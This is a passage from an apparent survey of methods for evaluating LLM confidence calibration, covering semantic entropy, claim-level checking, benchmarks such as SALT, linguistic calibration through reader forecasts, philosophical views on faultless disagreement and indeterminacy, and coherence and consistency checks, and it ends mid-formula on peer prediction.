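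They estimate the reference distribution by counting how often English Wikipedia states each answer. For the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they searched for places where keywords from the question appear together with a candidate answer, and used a language model to check that the text states the fact. They counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the distribution gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. They built such distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

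The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution p approximates another, p*:

Σ p* ln(p* ÷ p).

It is zero when the distributions match. Tomov and colleagues then measured how often a higher uncertainty score went with a higher error, where 0.5 is chance. They tested three models, each before and after instruction training. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treat as having one right answer per question, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the MAQA questions and 0.57 to 0.67 on the AmbigQA questions.

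The paper calls its reference distributions "ground truth". The counts behind them seem reliable, since two other large text collections gave similar distributions. But this agreement shows only that people write about Elsa more than Anna, and both answers are equally correct. Suppose a model says "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time. It is always right, yet its error against the reference distribution is about 0.9, the same as for a model that has only a 40% chance of answering a single-answer question correctly.

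The gap between mentions and correctness matters more for another of Tomov and colleagues' examples, which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. The number of times Wikipedia mentions metformin can't determine what a particular patient should take. The researchers defend their method by citing evidence that models' probabilities follow such counts, although they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach these distributions with unlimited data. Even if models did, the counts would be a good predictor of what models say, not a standard for what they should say.

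The distributions are therefore ground truth only for how often Wikipedia states each answer, and the near-chance scores show that semantic entropy is a poor guide to how far a model departs from those proportions. The results of Goloburda and colleagues are more relevant to a user who wants one correct answer, because they graded the answers for correctness. In their results, semantic entropy lost about a quarter of its value on average, rather than nearly all of it.

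### Expected similarity to a true response

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, propose a way to ignore harmless differences between answers without sorting the answers into groups. Their approach comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which one chooses the action with the highest expected benefit given one's beliefs.

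The evaluator first chooses a similarity measure, S(a, y), which is the benefit of giving answer a if the true response is y. The model's own answer distribution then serves as its belief about the true response. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to response y, the expected benefit of answer a is

V(a) = Σ p(y) × S(a, y).

In practice, the evaluator estimates V by averaging the similarity S between a and about ten sampled responses. Ideally, the model gives the answer with the highest V and uses that value as its confidence. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia outputs "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, and S is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise. The model should answer "Canberra" with a confidence of 0.6.

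The usual calibration condition then becomes a condition on benefit. For every value v,

average of S(a, y*) over the questions where V(a) = v, equals v,

where y* is the true response. If V is 0.6 for a group of answers, their average similarity to the true responses should be 0.6. Averaging the gaps gives a generalised ECE. Because S can take any value between 0 and 1, the formula also covers partial credit.

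Wang and Holmes give a case in which a similarity measure that compares only final answers clearly improves on semantic entropy. A model may be certain of an answer but support it with different facts each time. Semantic entropy is then high because few of the responses imply one another, while the similarity measure would give a confidence of 1.

In the desert animal example, the model's confidence depends heavily on the choice of S. If S is 1 only when both answers name the same animal, a model that draws evenly from ten animals has a V of 0.1. If the reference answers are also spread evenly over those ten, the average similarity is 0.1 too, so the model is perfectly calibrated at a confidence of 0.1 even though it is always right. The evaluator could instead set S to 1 whenever both animals live in the desert, which would give a confidence of 1. But she would then need to know which animals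 live in the desert, and she could use that knowledge to grade the answers directly.

At the extreme, S could depend only on the question and on answer a. The response y would then drop out of the formula, and V would be the evaluator's grade instead of a measure of the model's belief.

The method still relies on an assumption about truth, because Wang and Holmes define calibration using responses from a "true data distribution". This assumption is weaker than Huang and colleagues', because an evaluator can test calibration with one true response per question, without a distribution of grades for each answer. She could even replace the true distribution with a specific procedure, such as asking a randomly chosen teacher at a particular school to write the reference response. But if the task is an essay, a calibrated model would then be predicting how similar its essay is to that teacher's,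 and an excellent essay with a different argument could score badly.

In experiments on five question-answering datasets, V generally had a lower calibration error than two methods that ask the model whether its answer is correct. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions that a model may repeat consistently. Most questions in these datasets have one right answer, so the result is limited evidence about questions with several right answers.

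Translation is a better test, because a sentence usually has many good translations. Wang and Holmes scored translations from English into Tamil and Kurdish by how closely their wording matched a reference translation. The average calibration error was 0.083 for GPT-4o and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a good translation in different words gets a low overlap score, so GPT-4o's low error shows that it predicted overlap with the reference fairly well, not that it predicted quality.

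### A test for harmless variety

The most direct way to tell harmless variety from doubt is to grade each answer separately. Goloburda and colleagues make the same distinction. They attribute variety to the question if a reply matches any valid answer, and to a gap in knowledge if it matches none.

An evaluator can sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning, and have a knowledgeable person grade one from each group. The grader compares each answer with the question and doesn't mark it down for differing from the others. The share of the ten answers that fall in passing groups estimates the chance that the model's next answer will be right.

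| Ten sampled answers | Share that pass | What the evaluator should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different desert animals | 1.0 | The variety is harmless |
| Ten different authors, one of them right | 0.1 | The model doesn't know |
| "Polar bear" ten times | 0 | The model is repeating a mistake |
| "256" six times and "21" four times, for Pac-Man | 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the reading | The user should say which number he wants |

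Essays will rarely fall into groups that deserve the same grade, so the evaluator would need a grade for each one. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

A grader can't judge answers to the Pac-Man question without knowing which reading the user meant. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that a system should look for ambiguity in the possible readings of a question rather than in the answers. If someone asks when *The Office* ended, a model that has learned only the American series' end date might give that date for the British series too, and its consistent answers would hide the ambiguity.

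Their method asks a model to list possible clarifications, merges those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the readings that remain. It doesn't apply to clear questions with several right answers, such as the one about desert animals. Averaged over three datasets, its best version detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 63.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best method that used answers. Both scores are closer to chance than to reliable detection, so an evaluator should have people check the list of readings.

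A live system usually has no knowledgeable person to grade its answers, and a model that grades its own guesses may accept ten wrong names for a book's author. Developers can still run the test on a sample of past questions. If nearly all the varied answers to recipe requests pass, for example, the system can stop treating variety in those answers as a sign of uncertainty.

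## Replacing one overall grade with questions that have settled answers

Grading each sampled answer works when a knowledgeable person can say whether it passes. A biography or a page of medical information is harder to pass or fail because it may be partly true and partly false. Researchers have tried two alternatives to a single grade. One splits the text into factual claims and checks the confidence attached to each. The other leaves the text ungraded and checks how well people can answer related questions after reading it.

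### Checking an answer claim by claim

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, describe an early version of the first approach. It has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, lists the claims in a paragraph, each as a short sentence.
2. It then finds the part of the paragraph that each claim came from.
3. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each word in that part. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the confidence in the claim.
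4. GPT-4 reads passages retrieved from Wikipedia and decides whether they support the claim. Supported claims count as correct.

The evaluator pools the claims from all the paragraphs and calculates the ECE and the Brier score as usual.

If the model gave the three words of a claim probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, their product is 0.27, and the claim's confidence is the cube root of that, 0.65. Taking the root stops long claims from scoring lower just because they are long. But the result measures how predictable the wording was, so a true claim in unusual words gets a low confidence. The researchers also match each claim to a whole sentence, so the birthplace and the year in "She was born in Leeds in 1950" would get the same confidence even if only one of them is right.

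LitCab itself is a small added layer that adjusts the model's word probabilities. If a correct claim has confidence p and an incorrect one has confidence p′, the training penalty is

max(0, 1 + p′ − p).

Both confidences lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always equals 1 + p′ − p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1 and p′ approaches 0. Like the absolute difference, it rewards exaggerated confidences, so the objective doesn't guarantee better calibration. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

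| Task | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.169 | 0.166 | 0.269 | 0.267 |
| Descriptions of Wikipedia topics | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.172 | 0.171 |
| Lists of names (QAMPARI) | 0.290 | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.142 |

LitCab produced a large improvement only on QAMPARI, where each claim can be checked against a reference list. It barely helped on biographies, where the Brier score was still worse than the 0.25 that would result from assigning every claim a confidence of 0.5.

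Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the biographies, raising the ECE to 0.246. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperature only to correct claims, so the data contained no mistakes to lower the fitted confidence. Majority labels cause a similar bias by leaving out the minority votes.

### Why single claims look worse calibrated than whole answers

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, compared several sources of confidence. They had seven open models write biographies of 500 people, answers to 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and descriptions of 7,917 things people had asked chatbots about. GPT-4o split all of these texts into atomic claims, each a single piece of information that makes sense on its own, and checked the claims using Wikipedia and Google Search.

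The researchers tested two kinds of confidence. For the first, a model answers the same question 20 more times, and another model checks whether each new answer supports the claim. For the second, the researchers ask the model about the claim directly, either with a true-or-false question or by requesting a rating from 0 to 10.

The first kind depends on how the evaluator treats answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose 6 of the 20 new answers support a claim, one contradicts it and 13 don't mention it. The share that support it is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 if the evaluator counts all 20, but 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.86 if the evaluator ignores the 13. On biographies, counting the answers that didn't mention the claim gave an ECE of 0.10 to 0.14 for the three smallest models, and ignoring them gave 0.37 to 0.42. Ignoring them probably did worse because a model that invents a detail about someone's life rarely invents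 the same one again.

However, a true but minor detail can also appear in few samples. This kind of confidence was lowest in the middle of answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because openings and endings contain general statements that recur in most samples, while the middle contains specific facts that vary. The confidence therefore partly measures how often a model mentions something. Harmless variation distorts other agreement-based methods in the same way.

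Their main finding is that models are worse calibrated on single claims than on whole answers. The confidence in a whole answer is the average confidence in its claims, and its score is the share of its claims that are correct. These are the results for biographies:

| Model | Source of confidence | ECE, single claims | ECE, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20 more answers | 0.100 | 0.056 |
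| Llama 3 8B | True-or-false question | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 more answers | 0.137 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B | True-or-false question | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 more answers | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2 7B | True-or-false question | 0.265 | 0.148 |

The paper gives both figures for 45 combinations of model, dataset and source of confidence. The ECE was higher for single claims in 41 of them, and in the other four it was lower by less than one percentage point.

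Averaging explains much of this. Suppose an answer has ten claims with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with a confidence of 0.5, and 70% of each group are correct. The average confidence for the whole answer is 0.7, which matches the share of correct claims, but confidence is 0.2 too high for the first group and 0.2 too low for the second. A low ECE for whole answers is therefore weak evidence that a reader can rely on the confidence given for a single claim.

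The reported Brier scores are also worse for single claims, but this is weaker evidence. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 20 independent claims a probability of 0.8. Its expected Brier score is 0.16 for the claims, but its expected squared error for the share correct is 0.16 ÷ 20 = 0.008. The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but the share is easier to predict than any one claim.

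On biographies, model size made a difference for only one of the two kinds of confidence. The ECE of the 0-to-10 ratings was 0.268 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.106 for the 70-billion-parameter version, while the ECE of confidence based on 20 more answers was 0.100 for both. Combining the two kinds reduced the smaller model's ECE to as little as 0.041. Because these are 2024 models and the larger one's ratings were better calibrated, current models may be better at judging their own claims, although this comparison can't show how much better.

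Errors by the checker limit how much we can trust such figures. The researchers compared GPT-4o's work with their own on 30 samples and found an error rate of 6.4%, which includes badly split claims as well as wrong verdicts. If 6.4% of the verdicts were wrong at random, claims with a 95% chance of being correct would pass only 89% of the time. On those claims, a perfectly calibrated model would then look six points overconfident.

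### Long answers with one known solution

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this problem by not using a checker. Its benchmark, SALT, consists of tasks whose long answers have exactly one correct form, which a program computes in advance. The main analysis uses six tasks.

| Task | What the model writes | Units checked |
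|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complementary letter for each letter in a sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from some formulas | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All the words of one kind in a passage, such as colours, in order | 6,000 |
| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
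| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 863 |

A unit is the smallest part that means something by itself, such as one matrix entry. The program compares each unit with the one in the same position in the solution. The researchers tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Confidence identified bad lines better than bad units. When Amit and colleagues compared a correct unit with an incorrect one from the same answer, the correct unit had higher confidence only 45% to 70% of the time for many models, where 50% is chance. Someone reading a single answer needs this comparison to find the mistake in it.

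On average, ECE was slightly lower for single units than for lines, although the difference was statistically significant in only two of the six tasks. This pattern differed from the one in the 2025 study, but the two studies also used different methods. A line in SALT is correct only if all of it matches, while a whole answer in the earlier study gets the average of its claims, which lets errors cancel. Amit and colleagues also adjusted the confidence scores before measuring ECE, and the earlier study didn't. So smaller parts are not always worse calibrated.

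The adjustment that gave the lowest ECE also made the ranking worse, and the researchers report each measure using the adjustment that gave the best result for it. A developer who has to choose one set of confidence scores will probably do worse than reported on at least one measure.

Reasoning before answering improved the models' accuracy by 78% and ECE by 61% in relative terms, and the gain in accuracy explained the gain in calibration. But reasoning also worsened the ranking measure by 23%, so the models' confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were wrong.

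Mistakes also came in clusters. When 15% of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, later units were correct only about half the time. To test whether earlier mistakes caused later ones, the researchers changed letters in partly finished DNA answers and had the models continue. Adding errors lowered the accuracy of the next letter by more than correcting errors raised it. If essays behave similarly, 20 claims from one essay are much weaker evidence about calibration than 20 claims from different essays. To get a margin of error for ECE, an evaluator should therefore resample whole answers rather than individual claims.

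Even when the correct answer is known, the result depends on the scoring method. Suppose the correct DNA sequence is TACGTA and the model omits the second letter, writing TCGTA. Compared position by position, only the first of its five letters is right, although the model made a single error. The researchers also tried a method that allows for such shifts. It changed the results on some tasks, but they consider position-by-position scoring more realistic.

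Success on SALT doesn't show that a confidence method will work on essays. A SALT answer has only one correct wording, so a low word probability indicates uncertainty about the content. In an essay, it may only mean that the model could have put the point another way. Mistakes on SALT also come from misapplying a rule to material in the prompt, while an essay can go wrong because the model lacks a fact or misjudges what the reader wants.

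The results transfer only partly, even to other tasks with settled answers. The ranking of confidence methods on SALT's lines fairly closely matched their ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.74. It only weakly matched their ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

### What claim checking leaves out

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. The answer makes 20 claims about ibuprofen, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 18 of them are correct. The confidence matches the share correct, so the ECE is zero, and the Brier score is a respectable 0.09. But the answer omits the one fact she needed, that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. The omission doesn't affect either score because both are computed only from the claims the answer makes.

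The score would also be the same whether the two false claims were about the drug's history or its maximum dose. An evaluator could give dangerous errors more weight, but she would have to decide how much.

Padding an answer can improve its calibration score. If 14 of 20 claims with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. Adding 20 obviously true claims with a confidence of 1 halves the ECE to 0.1 without making the answer more useful.

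Removing doubtful claims can have a similar effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question, kept only the high-confidence claims and had a language model combine them into a new answer. The factuality score rose from 0.475 to 0.501 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.502 to 0.575 for Qwen2 7B. Accuracy improved, but the score can't show whether the new answers left out something readers needed.

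An evaluator can catch some omissions by having a pharmacist list the essential facts before seeing the answer, then checking whether the answer includes each one. The checks have settled answers, but the list depends on the pharmacist's view of what is essential. Several other qualities of an answer have no truth value that a claim checker could look up:

- **Relevance:** An encyclopedia can confirm when ibuprofen first went on sale, but not whether the date belongs in this answer.
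- **Emphasis:** A bleeding warning in half a sentence makes the same claim as one that takes up a paragraph.
- **Order:** The claims are equally true whether the warning comes first or last, but a hurried reader may see only the first.
- **Tone:** A frightening answer and a calm one can contain the same facts.
- **Advice that rests on values:** A checker can verify what the law says about unpaid loans between relatives. No source can verify that a man should put his savings ahead of his brother.

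### Calibrating the reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) start from how people use a text. A doctor who reads a model's note about a patient later has to choose a treatment, and to do that she has to estimate how likely each diagnosis is. The researchers ask whether reading the note leads her to calibrated estimates, and they don't grade the note itself.

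A user gives the model a prompt q, and the model writes a text z. A reader later faces a related question x with correct answer y. She uses the text to give each possible answer a probability, and f(x, z)_y is the probability she gives to y. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if her forecasts are calibrated.

If a doctor's forecasts are calibrated, she knows what to expect from her decisions. Suppose she gives a treatment that works only for condition A to every patient she thinks has a 60% chance of having A. The treatment should fail about 40% of the time.

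The training objective is a proper scoring rule, the log score, written as a reward:

maximise the average of log f(x, z)_y.

Because the rule is proper, the model earns more by passing on its doubt to the reader than by hiding it.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They turned each question into an open-ended request for a paragraph on the same subject.

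1. **Learning to state confidence.** The original model writes many paragraphs for each request. A larger language model summarises them in one paragraph and turns the frequency of each claim into a confidence statement. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the summary might give that answer 90% confidence. The researchers then train the model to write such summaries directly.
2. **Learning from forecasts.** The model writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer to the original trivia question, and reinforcement learning rewards the model with the log score. Using people for every forecast would be too slow, so the researchers trained two small models to act as the reader. One lists the possible answers that the paragraph mentions, and the other gives each a probability.

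The reward includes a penalty when the simulated reader's probabilities don't add up to 1. Another penalty keeps the model's writing close to that of the first stage, so that the model doesn't learn to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

The main comparison was with a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. Readers of the calibrated model's text had a much lower ECE, and their accuracy was at least as high. This held for human and simulated readers on TriviaQA, and for simulated readers on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, science exams and biomedicine, which weren't part of the training. The forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities, so the model hadn't lowered ECE by giving everything the same confidence.

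The researchers also tested the model on biographies of 500 people, a task it hadn't been trained on. They removed subjective claims, which a fact checker can't settle, and checked the rest one by one. The model again had a lower ECE and higher accuracy than the versions that don't express confidence. But even after the first stage alone, it was more accurate than the model trained for correctness, which the researchers attribute to a larger proportion of less precise claims. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from giving less detail.

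The theory guarantees less than these results might suggest. The reward is highest only when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution of answers, which a model with gaps in its knowledge won't achieve. Band and colleagues acknowledge that when the reward is merely close to its maximum, proper scoring rules don't guarantee even weaker kinds of calibration. The ECE they report measures one of those weaker kinds, so the support for the method is mainly experimental.

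This kind of calibration also depends on the reader. The researchers told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which real readers won't do. Many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave much less room for interpretation than phrases such as "I believe". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* addresses the ambiguity of such phrases.

### When the related questions are badly chosen or unsettled

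The reward depends entirely on the questions that readers have to answer. In the training described above, the request for each paragraph came from the question the reader would face, so the request always indicated roughly what to cover. But real readers often have questions that nobody anticipated.

Suppose the developers of a medical system include 99 questions about ibuprofen's dose and common side effects for every one about warfarin. A text that omits the warfarin warning might leave the reader at 50% on that yes-or-no question, which raises the penalty on it by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaged over 100 questions, the increase is about 0.007. The penalty therefore gives the model almost no incentive to include the warning, and none if no question covers warfarin. The developers could choose questions by how much harm a wrong answer would do, but that would require a judgement about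 importance, much like the pharmacist's list.

The method also assumes that, once the question is known, its answer doesn't depend on the prompt or the model's text. The assumption is reasonable for "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" but fails for "What is the diagnosis?" if the details that identify the patient are only in the prompt. The evaluator can fix this by adding those details to the question.

The assumption also fails when the question is about the model's own text, such as "Would a counsellor approve of this advice?", because the model can change the answer by changing the advice. If 70% of counsellors would approve and the reader correctly forecasts 0.7, the average reward is −0.61. If the advice is so bad that every counsellor would reject it and the reader correctly forecasts 0, the reward is zero, the highest possible. Training would therefore favour advice whose approval rate is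 easy to predict, even when the advice is bad. The outcomes to forecast therefore can't simply be the grades of the model's own answers, which are what a target correctness distribution describes.

Questions about values, such as "Should the man lend his brother money?", have no recorded answer to score a forecast against. If developers use one counsellor's opinion as the answer, the model will learn to predict counsellors' opinions, even though its text may seem to be about what is right.

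Another option is to ask what a counsellor drawn at random from a named group would advise without seeing the text. This question has a definite answer that the text can't influence, but anyone forecasting it would still be forecasting opinion.

### Choosing between the two

Claim checking suits texts from which readers take individual facts, such as a biography that a journalist might quote. It needs a reliable source to check against. It also shows where an answer is wrong, so it helps with editing. Amit and colleagues, citing 2026 work by Goren and colleagues, note that revising the faulty parts of a long answer is more efficient than discarding the whole answer.

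Readers' forecasts suit texts that people use to make decisions, provided the evaluator knows those decisions and can find out the correct answers. A hospital pharmacy, for example, could collect the questions that patients ask after reading its leaflets. Unlike claim checking, forecasts can reveal a warning that is missing or that readers overlook. But they won't reveal a false statement if none of the questions is about it.

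For the ibuprofen answer, it makes sense to use both. Pharmacists could write the questions from real enquiries and withhold them from the model, and a separate check could look for false claims. If the budget covers only one, the forecasts are probably the better choice, because the most dangerous fault was an omission.

For the loan advice, the evaluator can check the legal and financial claims and readers' forecasts of what a named group would recommend. She can report how well calibrated the model is on each, but neither result would give her a confidence level for the recommendation itself.

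## What can be checked when no judgement settles the answer

A confidence level for the recommendation itself would need a fact about whether the man should lend his brother money. Nobody can look that fact up, and philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. If they don't, an evaluator has no outcome to test the confidence against.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse is better than Picasso, while Felicity thinks Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about them carefully. He calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to show that this can't happen:

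1. Either Matisse is better or he isn't.
2. If he is, Felicity believes something untrue. If he isn't, Olivia does.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. So one of them has made a mistake.

Kölbel rejects the view that "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse", which would imply that the two women don't really disagree. Suppose someone thinks on Monday that Matisse is better, looks at more paintings, and changes his mind by Wednesday. He can then say that Monday's belief about Matisse was false but that he really did prefer Matisse on Monday. He couldn't say this if the belief that Matisse is better had the same content as the belief that he prefers Matisse.

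Kölbel instead revises step 3. He makes truth relative to a perspective, much as "it is raining" can be true at noon and false at midnight, and counts a belief as a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's perspective. John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), makes truth depend on the standards of whoever assesses the claim. His version is easier to apply when a language model that has never eaten sardines calls them tasty, because the user's tastes would decide whether the claim is true for that user.

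On either version, "this answer is 70% likely to be correct" is incomplete until someone names a perspective. "Matisse is better" could have a probability of 1 by Olivia's standards and 0 by Felicity's. The average, 0.5, is the chance that one of them, picked at random, would agree, so it measures acceptance rather than correctness. *Disagreement relativism and doxastic revision* concludes that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to revise its belief, so a split panel wouldn't be a reason for doubt.

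### Low confidence in a claim and in its negation

Some claims may have no determinate answer from any perspective. An earlier example was a 120-word thank-you note that was supposed to be short. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, proposes that people who treat a claim as indeterminate have degrees of belief in it and in its negation that add up to less than 1. He constructs these degrees of belief, Q, from an ordinary probability function, P:

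Q(A) = P(it is determinate that A).

Suppose P assigns 0.2 to the note being determinately short, 0.1 to its being determinately not short, and 0.7 to its being a borderline case. Then the degree of belief Q is 0.2 for "the note is short" and 0.1 for "the note is not short". Q is still 1 for "the note is either short or not short", because Field keeps classical logic and gives up only the usual rule for adding probabilities. Q and P agree on any claim that is certain to be determinate.

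If Field is right, low confidence that an answer is correct needn't mean high confidence that it is wrong. Suppose a model has 20% confidence that a note meets the length requirement and 10% confidence that it fails. A user who sees only "20% likely to meet the length requirement" will probably infer that the note is 80% likely to fail, so the model would have to report both numbers.

Other philosophers recommend different attitudes. *Indeterminacy and Triviality* lists middling confidence, suspension of judgement, rejection and a special mode of uncertainty. So one model could give the borderline note a confidence of 0.5 and another a confidence of 0, and a serious theory would support each.

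An evaluator can't use a scoring rule to choose between them if the answer is neither right nor wrong, because the penalty depends on which it is. She can use a panel's vote instead, but she is then scoring a prediction of the vote.

### The realist reply

Field distinguishes questions that nobody can answer from questions that have no answer. There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that no one could ever check. Realists about taste or morality can likewise say that contested questions have correct answers that people have no way to verify.

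They can also explain why some disagreements seem faultless. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends the view that, in at least some of these cases, one person believes something false although both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* (Schafer, 2011) argues that such disagreements about taste are compatible with realism, and *Faultless Moral Disagreement* makes a similar case for morality. If these papers are right, we can't infer from a faultless disagreement that there is no objective truth. Cohnitz and Marques describe this inference in *Disagreements*, their survey of the debate.

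Kölbel finds this puzzling because, if Olivia and Felicity have all the relevant evidence and reason flawlessly, it is hard to see how one of them could be wrong. If the evidence was insufficient, they should have been more cautious. A realist could accept the point about caution and conclude that both should be less confident.

If the realists are right, calibration is meaningful for contested claims, because some definite share of the claims to which a model gives 0.7 is true. The model is overconfident if that share is 0.5, but nobody can measure the share. An evaluator could test the model on questions that people have since settled, though these may differ from the ones still open. For example, conjectures that mathematicians have proved are probably easier on average than those they haven't.

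| View | What "70% likely to be correct" would mean | What an evaluator could score |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | A 70% chance of matching a fact | Nothing until someone establishes the fact |
| "Better" means "I prefer it" | A 70% chance that a particular person prefers it | That person's preference |
| Truth relative to a perspective | Nothing until someone names a perspective | Verdicts from that perspective |
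| Field's account of indeterminacy | 70% confidence that the answer is determinately correct | Clear cases only |

An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute before testing a model, because several checks need no verdict on the answers.

### Coherence

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Suppose an evaluator asks a model, in separate conversations, how likely it is that essay A is better than essay B and that B is better than A. If the model's answers are 0.7 and 0.5, and ties are impossible, the probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they can't both be right.

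If the model had reported 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B instead of 0.7 and 0.5, it would have scored better whichever essay is better. The two Brier penalties would have added up to 0.32 instead of 0.34 if A is better, and 0.72 instead of 0.74 if B is better. This doesn't make 0.6 the right probability, because the original mistake could have been entirely in the 0.7 or entirely in the 0.5.

Incoherence can also prove miscalibration, even if nobody judges the outputs. Suppose a model gives the probability that each essay in a pair is the better one, and these probabilities average 0.6 over 100 pairs. One essay in each pair is better, so exactly half of the 200 claims are true. The model's average confidence is therefore 10 percentage points too high, and its ECE is at least 0.1.

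The evaluator can also test groups of three. In any ranking without ties, either one or two of the claims "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so their probabilities must add up to between 1 and 2. A model that gives each claim a probability of 0.7 fails, even if its two probabilities for each pair add up to 1.

The philosophical views change what counts as a failure. If it can be indeterminate which essay is better, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 for a claim and its negation are acceptable, but 0.7 and 0.5 aren't, because Field's degrees of belief in the two never add up to more than 1. If truth depends on a perspective, the evaluator has to specify the same one in both conversations. Otherwise, the model might have judged the essays by their arguments in one and by their style in the other, and both probabilities could be acceptable.

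A coherent model can still be wrong throughout. It could set the probability that essay A is better than essay B to A's word count divided by their combined word count. If essays A, B and C have 600, 300 and 200 words, this gives 0.67 that A beats B, 0.6 that B beats C and 0.25 that C beats A. The total is 1.52, so the model passes the coherence check, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

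### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasts raise a similar problem until their outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues generate sets of logically related questions, collect a model's forecasts, and measure how much a trader would be guaranteed to win by betting against them. In one example, a forecaster gives each of the two main US parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. A trader could sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

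On the resolved questions, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. This makes consistency a useful early signal of accuracy when outcomes are years away.

Consistency is still only a signal of accuracy. A forecaster that gives every question a probability of 0.5 passes the test on any claim and its negation, though it fails when exactly one of three candidates will win, because its probabilities add up to 1.5. Developers could also train a model to be consistent without improving its knowledge of the world. Election results will eventually expose this, but essays and moral advice have no such results to show whether more consistent models are also more accurate, so the correlation found for forecasts may not carry over.

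### Stability under rewording

If a model gives an essay 0.9 when asked "How good is this?" and 0.5 when asked "How would you rate this?", at least one of the numbers reflects the wording. Xia and colleagues propose three measures of such effects, none of which requires knowing whether an answer is correct:

- **Robustness** is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence in the same answer across reworded prompts. Confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so robustness is about 0.92.
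- **Stability** is the same calculation for differently worded answers with the same meaning, while the prompt stays fixed.
- **Sensitivity** measures how much more the confidence changes between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

They tested ten ways of obtaining confidence from 11 models, including GPT-4o. The table shows results for three of these methods on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, averaged over the models.

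| Source of confidence | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model states | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Model's verdict on whether its answer is true | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Prediction from the model's internal state after reading the question | 0.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The stated probabilities changed little under rewording, but they were off by 61 percentage points on average. The prediction from the internal state was the best calibrated of the three but had no sensitivity. It uses only the question, so it would give a right answer and a wrong answer to that question the same confidence.

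The rewordings were mild, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and the questions were all factual and in English. Results for contested questions could be worse. An evaluator could test sensitivity on those questions by reversing an essay's conclusion and checking whether the model's confidence changes. A model with 0.9 confidence in both "assisted dying should be legal" and "assisted dying should not be legal" is incoherent, even if its confidence is stable under rewording.

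### Peer prediction

When nobody can verify an answer, an evaluator may at least want to know that her raters are reporting what they really think. Peer prediction methods score people by comparing their reports with each other. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The score of someone who gives answer k is

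ln(x_k ÷ y_k) + α Σ x_j ln(p_j ÷ x_j).

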